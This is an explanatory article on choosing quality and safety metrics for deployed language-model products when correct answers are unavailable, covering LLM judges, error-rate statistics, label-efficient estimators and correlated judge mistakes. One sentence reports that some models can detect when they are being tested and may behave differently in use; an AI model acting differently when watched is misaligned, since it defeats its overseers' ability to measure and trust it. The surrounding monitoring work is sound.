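# Choosing safety and quality metrics for deployed LLM systems without ground-truth labels

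## Monitoring an LLM system when no correct answers are available

Companies build large language models (LLMs), programs that write text in reply to text, into products that answer customers, draft documents and tutor schoolchildren. Once a product is live, its operators need to know whether its answers are still good and safe. They could measure this directly by counting the bad answers, but that requires a ground-truth label for each answer, which is a trusted judgment of whether it was acceptable, usually from a qualified person or a later outcome. Almost no answers in live traffic ever receive such a label.

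Operators therefore monitor a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality or safety they cannot observe directly. Every proxy is sometimes wrong, and without labels its errors are as hard to detect as the system's own. To choose a proxy and set its alert threshold, operators need to know how it performed in settings where labels were collected.

### Why the labels are missing

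Code can check some outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the company that makes the Claude models, uses the example of a refund request to a support assistant. Code can verify that the assistant checked the customer's identity, that the refund went through and that it was no more than $100, but not whether the assistant explained the decision clearly or showed sympathy. A simple question may also have several correct answers.

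Comparing wording automatically doesn't work for open-ended answers, because two support replies can solve the same problem and share hardly a phrase. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* with test questions such as a request for an engaging travel post about Hawaii, which has no reference answer. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE were of no use to them, because they score an answer by how closely its wording overlaps with a reference.

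People can judge such answers, but doing so is slow and expensive. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested cheaper substitutes for expert verdicts, using a trusted label that cost 16 times as much as an automated one. Specialist subjects also need specialist reviewers. For *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses to people in serious distress. The clinicians reached the same verdict on a response only 71% to 77% of the time. A metric that perfectly copied one clinician's verdicts would still differ from another's in roughly a quarter of cases, so "ground truth" in such a field means only the best verdict available.

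Waiting for outcomes does not make up for the missing correct answers. A customer who closes the chat may have solved the problem, or may have given up and phoned instead. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote a description of labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 sources, that intervention can also make a label impossible to obtain. If a human agent corrects a wrong refund before it goes out, nobody learns what the mistake would have cost.

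When privacy rules keep user data inside the production environment, engineers often cannot see any real traffic. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a Microsoft productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users, where compliance rules cover queries, responses and documents. Microsoft runs a language model inside the protected environment to classify each session along 21 dimensions, including the user's intent, the formality of the language and the kind of output the user expects. Only those descriptors leave the environment. Engineers can tell from them that the mix of requests has changed, but not whether an answer was right.

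Anthropic has a milder version of the same restriction. According to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, internal controls limit how and when engineers may open a conversation, particularly one that the user has not submitted as feedback. The conversations that staff can most easily read and label are therefore the ones users complained about, which are a poor guide to the rest of the traffic.

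### Tests before release and monitoring of live traffic

Before release, a team writes its own test cases, decides in advance what a good answer must contain, runs the same cases on every new version and reads as many of the results as it likes. After release, users supply the requests. Anthropic's guide lists as an advantage of production monitoring that it "provides ground truth on how agents actually perform", and as a drawback that it "lacks ground truth for grading". Both points are fair because they use "ground truth" in different senses. Live traffic consists of real requests and replies, which a test set can't be guaranteed to contain, but it has no labels showing whether the replies are correct.

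A test score is not an estimate of how often the live system fails. OpenAI tested its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental-health conversations. An automated grader scored a previous version at 27% compliance with the desired behaviour and the October 2025 version at 92%, so non-compliant responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%. For challenging mental-health conversations in live traffic, OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65%. The company had picked the test cases because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warned that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

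Test sets also become outdated. Levit and colleagues point out that if a set over-represents some kinds of request and omits others, the average score will be too high or too low, and engineers will then tune the product for requests that don't match those of real users. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

The same automated graders can be used for both testing and monitoring. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 graders used at MagicSchool, a company that supplies AI tools to teachers and pupils. Each grader looks for a single kind of failure. The company runs them on new products before launch, on proposed changes to existing products, and on samples of live traffic. Staff can write cases whose correct verdict they already know for the first two uses, but not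 for live traffic.

### Quality and safety

Quality means that an answer is correct, relevant and complete. Safety concerns harmful content and mishandled crises, such as replying only about delivery times to a customer who mentions suicide. It also concerns needless refusals, because an operator who tracks only harmful content will reward an assistant that refuses every request, even though such an assistant would be useless.

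Companies differ in which failures they treat as safety problems and which as quality problems. MagicSchool classes needless refusals under output quality, along with truncated replies and mathematical errors, and puts false factual claims in its "critical" category, along with student safety and discriminatory framing. That seems reasonable for a classroom. Measuring each failure separately matters more than which category it goes in, because an average over all of them can stay flat while one gets worse.

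Safety and quality metrics differ more in how rare the measured problems are than in how the metrics are defined. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages indicate possible signs of a mental-health emergency involving psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. A response to any of these messages could go badly wrong, but only some fraction do. OpenAI cautions that at such low rates, a small change in the method of measurement can shift the result considerably. An operator may be content with a rough estimate of the share of incomplete answers, but will also want to find the particular conversations in which a crisis was mishandled.

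A flag marks a single conversation as needing attention, while an alarm signals that a rate or distribution has changed over time. A metric can be good enough for alarms but useless for flags.

### The families of proxy metric

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another system's output against written criteria. Zheng and colleagues, who gave the method its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", described versions that compare two answers, grade a single answer, or grade with a reference solution. Operators monitoring live traffic mostly have to grade single answers without a reference solution. They learn whether a second model, given particular criteria and context, rates the output as acceptable. The amount of context varies, and many of MagicSchool's graders receive only a single reply, without the pupil's message or the earlier conversation, so they cannot assess whether the reply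 addressed the question.

Other scores are calculated from the output itself. Uncertainty scores use the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words. For example, in *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) summarise how spread out those probabilities were across a response, use a small classifier to predict the response's quality from that summary, and average the predictions over a subject area. The spread measures how uncertain the model was about its wording, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer. For subjective tasks, they trained the classifier on an LLM judge's scores, so it predicts a score that is itself a proxy for quality.

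Source checks and safety classifiers also belong to this family. A source check tests whether the retrieved documents support the claims in an answer. If the refund policy on file is out of date, an answer that matches it passes even though it is wrong. A safety classifier is a model trained to recognise harmful text, and its score indicates how closely an output resembles the kinds of harm in its training examples.

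An operator can measure embedding drift without judging any single answer. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. Drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs, outputs or scores. Comparing this week's embeddings with those from a reference period shows whether conversations have changed, but not whether they have become worse. Naveed and colleagues observe that inputs can shift without any loss of performance, and that a stable distribution does not guarantee correct answers.

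User signals include thumbs-down clicks, complaints, requests for a human agent and abandoned chats. They show how the users who chose to react felt about the response. Anthropic describes such feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. In a workshop reported by Rao and colleagues, one participant expected automated surveys to get replies only from unhappy users, if they got any. Positive feedback can also be misleading, because a customer who receives a friendly but wrong answer may click thumbs-up.

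### How to describe a metric's mistakes

Suppose a metric labels every conversation "failure" or "pass", and a trusted reviewer does the same. Each conversation then falls into one of four groups, depending on the two labels.

| | Metric marks it as a failure | Metric passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer calls it a failure | *a* (caught) | *b* (missed) |
| Reviewer calls it acceptable | *c* (false flag) | *d* (correctly passed) |

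The true failure rate is the share of outputs that the reviewer calls failures, (*a* + *b*) divided by the total. The apparent failure rate, which a dashboard shows, is the share that the metric flags as failures, (*a* + *c*) divided by the total. The two rates are equal only when there are as many missed failures (*b*) as false flags (*c*), and even then the metric can be wrong about many individual outputs.

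Three further quantities describe the errors:

- Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the metric marks as failures, *a* / (*a* + *b*).
- Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that the metric passes, *d* / (*c* + *d*).
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures, *a* / (*a* + *c*).

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one row of the table, so a change in how common failures are does not by itself alter them. Precision is calculated from both rows, so it depends heavily on how common failures are. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

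Papers use different names and conventions for these measures, which makes it easy to compare their numbers incorrectly. OpenAI's "recall" is sensitivity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) treats a failure as the positive case, so its true-positive rate is sensitivity as defined above and its false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a correct answer as the positive case, which swaps the two terms. Its "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which is called specificity here, and its "specificity" is called sensitivity here. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity under the definitions above would have 97% sensitivity and 90% specificity under that paper's definitions.

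Operators can't fill in the table from live traffic alone because it lacks the reviewer's verdicts. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a small set of outputs that have both human labels and metric scores. Shen and colleagues assume this arrangement, with a few expensive human labels and a much larger pool of cheap judge labels. They also warn that a judge's reliability is rarely uniform. A single pair of error rates combines easy and hard cases, so it can mislead if the mix in live traffic differs from the mix in the sample.

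### A support assistant as a running example

A hypothetical customer-support assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day. Its true failure rate is 1%, so 1,000 conversations fail on an average day. A failure is anything a trusted reviewer would reject, such as a misquoted refund deadline or a refusal to discuss an ordinary order. At three minutes per conversation, people would need 5,000 hours to read one day's conversations, so the company has an LLM judge grade them all instead. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%.

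The company running the assistant wouldn't know those percentages, which are assumed for the example. It would have only the judge's verdicts and perhaps a few hundred human labels. It would have to use these to estimate how often the assistant fails, choose which conversations to read, and determine whether this week is worse than last.

Four kinds of evidence help establish how well an operator can monitor an LLM system without correct answers. Mathematical results address what the operator can infer about the true failure rate from an imperfect judge, and how many human labels this requires. Controlled experiments, in which researchers already have the right verdicts, test whether a metric tracks those verdicts and what makes it less accurate. Records of deployed systems, including incident reports, can show which failures the metrics caught or missed in real traffic and how much staff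 time went to false flags. Surveys of practice can show which metrics operators rely on and how often anyone has checked them against labels.

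## What theory says about estimating a failure rate with an imperfect judge

If the support company knew how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it could calculate the assistant's true failure rate from the share of responses the judge flags. But it has only estimates of those error rates, and when the true failure rate is 1%, small errors in the estimates can make the result wrong by more than the failure rate itself.

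### From the apparent rate to the true rate

On an average day 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations fail. With a sensitivity of 90%, the judge flags 900 of them. The other 99,000 conversations are acceptable, but with a specificity of 97% the judge flags 3% of those too, which adds 2,970 false flags. The dashboard shows 3,870 flags, an apparent failure rate of 3.87%. As a formula:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

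Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives a version that is easier to read:

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For this judge, the apparent rate is 3% plus 0.87 times the true rate. An assistant that never failed would still have an apparent rate of 3%. If the true rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the apparent rate would rise only from 3.87% to 4.74%.

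*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the true failure rate at which missed failures and false flags cancel out. For this judge, that rate is about 23%. The apparent rate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when the true rate is above it.

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

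true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the judge's real error rates, this is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87, which is exactly 1%.

If the company instead believes that the specificity is 98%, the correction gives a failure rate of about 2.1%, twice the true rate. If it believes 96%, the correction gives −0.15%, which is impossible. A mistake about sensitivity causes a much smaller error. If the company believes the sensitivity is 80% when it is actually 90%, the correction gives 1.1%. Shen and colleagues find the same imbalance in their own estimator. At a true failure rate of 1%, a one-point error in the assumed specificity causes 99 times as much bias as a one-point error in the assumed sensitivity.

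Estimating specificity to within one percentage point takes a lot of labelling. Even with 500 acceptable conversations labelled by people, the 95% margin of error on a specificity of 97% is about ±1.5 percentage points.

All formulas below are in terms of failures, though some of the source papers state them for correct answers. Converting them does not change the denominator of the correction.

### Youden's J and why weak judges give noisy estimates

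The denominator of the correction is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It equals the share of true failures that the judge flags minus the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, here 90% minus 3%, or 0.87. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a J of 0 flags true failures and acceptable outputs at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about failure and the correction would divide by zero.

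J is also the number of points the apparent rate moves when the true rate moves by one point. To recover the true rate, the company has to divide that movement by J, which scales up the random noise as well. Dividing an estimate by J multiplies its variance by 1/J², which is about 1.3 when J is 0.87 and 25 when J is 0.2.

The noise has three sources. Write *θ* for the true failure rate, *p* for the apparent rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. Let *n* be the number of conversations that only the judge has graded, and let the calibration sample contain *m*₁ failures and *m*₀ acceptable conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance, which in terms of failures is:

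variance ≈ [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ ] / *J*²

With 100,000 conversations a day, the first term is almost zero. The second is small because *θ*² is only 0.0001. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the third term, the one for specificity. If people label 500 randomly chosen conversations, of which about five will be failures, the corrected estimate has a standard error (its typical random error) of 0.89 percentage points, almost as large as the 1% rate the company is trying to measure.

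The company could do better by ignoring the judge. Counting the failures among the same 500 labelled conversations gives a standard error of 0.44 points, half that of the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is worse despite its 100,000 extra verdicts, because it uses the labels to measure the judge instead of the assistant.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a condition for when the judge is worth using in this way. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and a product that fails 1% of the time, the condition requires a specificity of about 99.3%. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J has to be at least 0.71 even at a failure rate of 50%, where the condition is easiest to meet. The paper also tests seven real judges against this condition, using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. None met it, though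 Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it, so whether a judge meets the condition depends on the task as well as the judge.

The correction removes the bias but produces wide intervals. In the paper's Chatbot Arena tests, with human labels on 10% of the comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate between 95% and 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. In its simulations, intervals built around the judge's raw rate hardly ever contained the true rate.

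### Prediction-powered inference

A different method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity altogether. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts that error. For the support assistant it would go like this:

1. The judge grades all 100,000 conversations and flags 3.87% of them.
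2. People label a random 500 that the judge has also graded. Suppose they find 5 failures (1.0%), while the judge flagged 19 (3.8%).
3. The company averages the human verdict minus the judge's verdict over those 500, which gives a gap of −2.8 points.
4. It adds the gap to the judge's overall rate: 3.87% − 2.8% = 1.07%.

The estimate is unbiased as long as the 500 conversations are a random sample of the traffic in question, but it is still noisy. The gap is nonzero whenever the judge makes a mistake, and this judge errs on about 3% of conversations, three times as often as the assistant fails. The estimate's standard error is 0.78 percentage points, again larger than the standard error from the human labels alone.

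A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = human failure rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on all traffic − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value for the support assistant is about 0.23. Used this way, the judge only shows whether the 500 labelled conversations happened to include unusually many or few that it would flag. The formulas give the following errors for the example, which are rough because the sample contains only about five failures.

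| Method, with 500 random human labels | Systematic error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | +2.87 points | 0.06 points |
| Human labels alone | none | 0.44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | close to none | 0.89 points |
| PPI | none | 0.78 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | close to none | 0.40 points |

The raw rate looks very precise but is almost four times too high. The best method is only slightly better than using the human labels alone. The company could get the same improvement by labelling 625 conversations instead of 500.

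This ordering is partly general. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for yes-or-no verdicts no standard method beats a well-tuned PPI++. They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and about 40 to 50 human labels each time. Both judges predicted people's preferences poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, while those from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide and so covered most of the possible range. Intervals around the raw judge rate were narrow, but in the worst cases they never contained the true value.

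Those contests were nearly even, and Chen and colleagues simulated no rates below 10%. The formulas still apply at 1%, but the approximations behind the intervals probably work less well with only a handful of failures.

Shen and colleagues get a slightly more accurate estimate from the same labels. They use the calibration sample to find a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then restrict the estimate to error rates within those ranges. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe model outputs, this cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Applying the method separately to conversations where the judge was more confident and those where it was less confident cut the error by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce.

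PPI can underestimate a failure rate that has risen since the labels were collected, which is a serious weakness for live monitoring. Suppose the company collected its 500 labels when the true failure rate was 1%, and the rate has since risen to 5% with no change in the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The apparent rate is now 7.35%. Rogan-Gladen correctly adjusts this to 5%. PPI subtracts the old gap between the judge's rate and the human-labeled rate and gets about 4.5%. PPI++ keeps most of its weight on the old human labels and gets about 1.8%, so it would miss most of the increase.

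*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proves that when only the true rate changes, Rogan-Gladen stays unbiased and PPI does not. PPI++ is the better method when a company labels a fresh random sample from the period it wants to measure, but a poor one when it labels once and reuses the result for months.

### Reusing one calibration sample for a different system

The Rogan-Gladen correction works with old labels only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and a new version of the assistant can change them. Suppose the company switches to a model that fails only 0.5% of the time but writes in a style the judge marks down (experiments on judge bias show that this happens), so that specificity falls from 97% to 96%. The apparent failure rate rises to 4.43%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 1.6%. The company would conclude that the new model fails more often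 than the old one, when it actually fails half as often.

The same reversal occurs in real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error from using system B's calibration sample to correct system A's failure rate:

error = [ *θ* × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − *θ*) × (difference in specificity) ] / *J*

Here *θ* is A's true failure rate, each difference is the judge's value on A minus its value on B, and J is calculated on B. Because the mismatch is divided by J, even a small one causes a large error when the judge is weak. When failures are rare, almost all of the error comes from the difference in specificity.

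Fiedler first simulated two models whose true accuracy differed by five points. When the judge's J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, correcting both with a shared calibration sample gave a worse comparison than using the judge's raw rates. PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained fairly accurate.

Fiedler then used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, to compare two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged whether each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, led to the correct answer. A third of the questions were used for calibration. To imitate a company that has labels for its current model but not for a challenger, he applied the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers to both models.

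In biology, Gemma's true failure rate was 4.8 points lower than Qwen's. These were the estimates of the difference:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Gemma 4.8 points lower | Gemma 4.8 points lower |
| Judge's raw rates | 12.7 higher | 11.5 higher |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | 33.0 higher | 21.8 higher |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | 0.2 higher | 6.6 higher |
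| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 lower | 13.7 lower |

The raw rates already gave the difference the wrong sign, and the shared correction made the error much larger. With Mistral Large as judge, its 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points higher, so an analyst could not have told from it that the sign was wrong. Separate calibration removed this false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals then spanned around 100 points. Only PPI++ got the sign right, and it overstated the difference.

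Both judges accepted about 75% of Gemma's correct answers but 98% or 99% of Qwen's. Youden's J for the two judges was 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's. Measuring J separately for each model would have revealed the problem in advance, and Fiedler recommends doing so before sharing any calibration sample between models.

That check can't guarantee that a shared correction is safe, though. In mathematics the two models were nearly tied, with Gemma's failure rate 0.3 points lower, and the difference in J was small enough to be chance. The shared correction still put Gemma's failure rate 8.9 points higher with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. This is one benchmark with two small models, so it shows that such reversals can happen without unusual conditions, but not how often they happen.

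Switching to PPI++ while keeping the shared labels wouldn't help. To be unbiased for a new model, PPI++ would have to set its weight *λ* to 1/J, and Fiedler shows that it then becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction. A company that changes its assistant needs some labels on the new version's output.

### High agreement is not enough

People often summarise a judge by its agreement rate, the share of outputs on which it and a human reviewer reach the same verdict. The support company's judge agrees with reviewers on 96.9% of conversations, but it overstates the failure rate almost fourfold.

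Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain how both can be true. A judge that agrees with reviewers on a share *r* of outputs disagrees with them on 1 − *r*. False flags and missed failures offset each other in the estimated failure rate, so the estimate is off by the full 1 − *r* only when all the disagreements are of one kind. The support judge is close to this worst case, since it disagrees with reviewers on 3.07% of conversations and has a bias of 2.87 points.

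Comparing two systems is even harder, because the judge could overestimate one system's failure rate and underestimate the other's. Agreement of *r* on each system is enough to guarantee the right order only if the true rates differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). For systems two percentage points apart, this requires agreement above 99% on each.

Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which a judge reliably ranks models in the wrong order. Suppose one model grades several better ones by comparing their answers with its own, and the better models correctly answer every question that it does, plus some that it gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as errors, so the best model gets the worst score.

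Agreement is also a poor guide to whether a judge saves any labelling. If the assistant fails 1% of the time, a judge that flags 1% of conversations at random has no bias and agrees with reviewers on 98% of conversations, more often than the real judge does. But its J is zero, so it saves no labelling.

### The factor-of-two limit

The useful quantity is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reviewers' verdicts, which statisticians write as *ρ*. Dorner and colleagues prove that judge verdicts can stretch a set of human labels by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²), however many verdicts the judge supplies. In the terms used here:

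*ρ*² = *J*² × *θ*(1 − *θ*) / [ *p*(1 − *p*) ]

For the support judge, *ρ*² is 0.20, which gives a factor of 1.25, so 500 labels with PPI++ are worth about 625 without it. When failures are rare, *ρ*² is close to sensitivity multiplied by precision. The support judge helps so little because most of its flags are false. Only 900 of its 3,870 flags are real failures, a precision of 23%, and multiplying that by its sensitivity of 0.9 gives about 0.21.

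Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the system it grades. It applies when the judge disagrees with reviewers at least as often as the system fails, but still agrees with them at least half the time. For such a judge, *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Informally, the judge's mistakes are at least as common as the failures, so measuring the mistakes takes about as much work as measuring the failures directly.

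The proof assumes that every verdict is yes or no, that people label a simple random sample, and that the method is unbiased and uses only the verdicts from people and the judge. It does not assume any particular generation of models.

If the judge is more accurate than the system and makes only a fraction *ε* as many mistakes, the ceiling rises to 2/*ε*. For example, if a product fails 20% of the time and its judge errs 5% of the time, *ε* is 0.25 and the ceiling is eight. For the support assistant to reach the same ceiling, its judge could err on only 0.25% of conversations. A much more capable judge might still not be accurate enough, because the required error rate depends on the assistant's 1% failure rate and not on either model's general capability. Judges therefore save the least labelling on products that rarely fail.

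Dorner and colleagues name other ways around the limit. Checking an answer can be far easier than producing it, and a developer with plenty of labelled data can train a specialised grader. Choosing samples more carefully than at random can also help, although in their tests the gain rarely exceeded a factor of two over an equally well-chosen sample without a judge.

Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the judges were models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, yes-or-no verdicts could at best have cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than half, except when the strongest models of 2024 graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little. Stronger judges have since appeared, but so have stronger systems to grade, and the theorem depends only on the difference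 between judge and system.

### What a company can infer with no labels at all

With one judge and no labels, the company has one number, the apparent rate, and three unknowns: the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. It can narrow down the true rate only by making assumptions. If it assumes that the judge catches at least 80% of failures, then with an apparent rate of 3.87%, the true rate is at most 3.87 / 0.8, or 4.8%. If it also assumes that specificity is between 96% and 98%, the true rate is between zero and 2.4%.

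Such ranges reflect the uncertainty in the estimate, but they are wide, and their reliability depends on the assumptions behind them. Shen and colleagues show that if an analyst fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, more data reduces the variance but doesn't remove the resulting bias, so the estimate converges on a wrong value.

Using several judges might make it possible to estimate the failure rate without ground-truth labels. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers when nobody knows the truth. Their model treats the true verdict on each conversation as a hidden class, "failure" or "acceptable", and gives every judge its own sensitivity and specificity. With three judges, the unknowns are the true failure rate and two error rates per judge, seven in total. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns,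 whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers, just enough for the seven unknowns.

Software usually fits the model iteratively. It first treats the majority vote as the truth and estimates each judge's error rates against it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each conversation failed, re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

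The data can't show which of the two hidden classes contains the failures, because swapping the class labels fits the data equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) resolves this by using the majority vote, which assumes that most judges are better than chance.

The model also assumes that once the true verdict is fixed, the judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges can then flag the same conversations more often than chance only because those conversations really failed. The covariance between their verdicts, a measure of how much they move together, is *θ*(1 − *θ*) multiplied by the first judge's J and the second judge's J. The model estimates the quality of each judge from this covariance.

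If the judges share mistakes, the model also treats their agreement on those mistakes as evidence that they are accurate. In the extreme case, three identical copies of the support judge always agree, including on the 2,970 acceptable conversations that they all wrongly flag. The model then fits best if all three are perfect and the true failure rate is 3.87%. Adding a hundred more copies would only reduce the reported uncertainty around this wrong estimate.

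*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that the problem can arise even when the judges aren't identical. In the cases it constructs, every judge is better than chance, but the whole panel sometimes shifts together towards the wrong verdict. A method that assumes independence treats this shift as overwhelming evidence. It keeps making mistakes at a fixed rate however many judges are added, even if it is given each judge's exact error rates. A method that is given how the judges' mistakes are related can bring its errors close to zero.

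LLM judges often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey sampling, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% under independence.

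The panel scored 72.0%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of such gaps across four datasets. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 judges and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. People disagree about many of the items in both studies, so panels may do better on clearer cases. But judges from different companies didn't make independent mistakes about simple sentences, so they seem unlikely to do so about customer support.

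Asking one judge the same question many times is no substitute for a panel. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that a model's repeated verdicts on the same item were strongly correlated in every condition it examined, and that a hidden-class model that ignored this correlation was biased and overconfident. Even when judges are independent, quality may not fall into distinct classes. *AGORA* (2026) proves that if true quality is continuous, Dawid and Skene's model converges on the closest description its classes allow, which is still wrong, and its error cannot fall below a minimum level.

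Newer methods try to model shared mistakes. Balasubramanian and colleagues outperformed the independence-based methods on three datasets covering relevance, toxicity and summaries. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes another method, CARE, which models judges' biases and correlations without labels, and Kohli reports that it reduces errors in combining verdicts by up to 25%. These methods still depend on assumptions about how the judges' mistakes are related, which a company can't fully check without labels, and a mistake that every judge makes on the same conversations leaves no disagreement to detect.

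Disagreement between judges supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. If two judges give different verdicts on 4% of conversations, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one judge is wrong on 2% or more of all conversations. The company can establish this without labels and without assuming that the judges' errors are independent. If the assistant fails 1% of the time, at least one of the two judges is therefore subject to the factor-of-two limit.

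## Experiments on the biases of LLM judges

A judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the statistical formulas take as given, depend on how the company builds the judge, what information it gives the judge, and which irrelevant features of an answer can change the verdict. Researchers study these effects by changing one thing at a time, such as an answer's length, and counting how many verdicts change.

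### How to build a judge for monitoring

Zheng and colleagues established the use of LLMs as judges in 2023. They found that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons between two chatbot answers, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure is now outdated, and it comes from a model choosing the better of two answers to general questions, whereas a monitoring judge has to decide whether a single answer is acceptable.

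A judge of this kind is mostly a prompt. The support company could use the following one to check what its assistant tells customers about refunds:

> You will see a customer's conversation with a support assistant, the assistant's last reply, and the refund policy in force that day. Fail the reply if it gives a deadline, amount or condition that contradicts the policy, or omits a condition that would stop this customer from getting a refund. Ignore tone, length and layout. First copy the sentence of the policy that decides the matter. Then explain your decision in one or two sentences. End with one word: PASS, FAIL or UNCLEAR. Use UNCLEAR if the policy does not settle the question.

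The prompt covers one kind of failure, so staff can tell what has gone wrong when the failure rate rises. Courtesy and crisis handling would each need a separate judge.

It also has the judge give a verdict instead of a score out of ten, because judges use fine scales badly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate single responses to 5,000 prompts, with ten ratings for each response. The ratings varied from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. According to the paper, this is because most responses look strong when judged in isolation.

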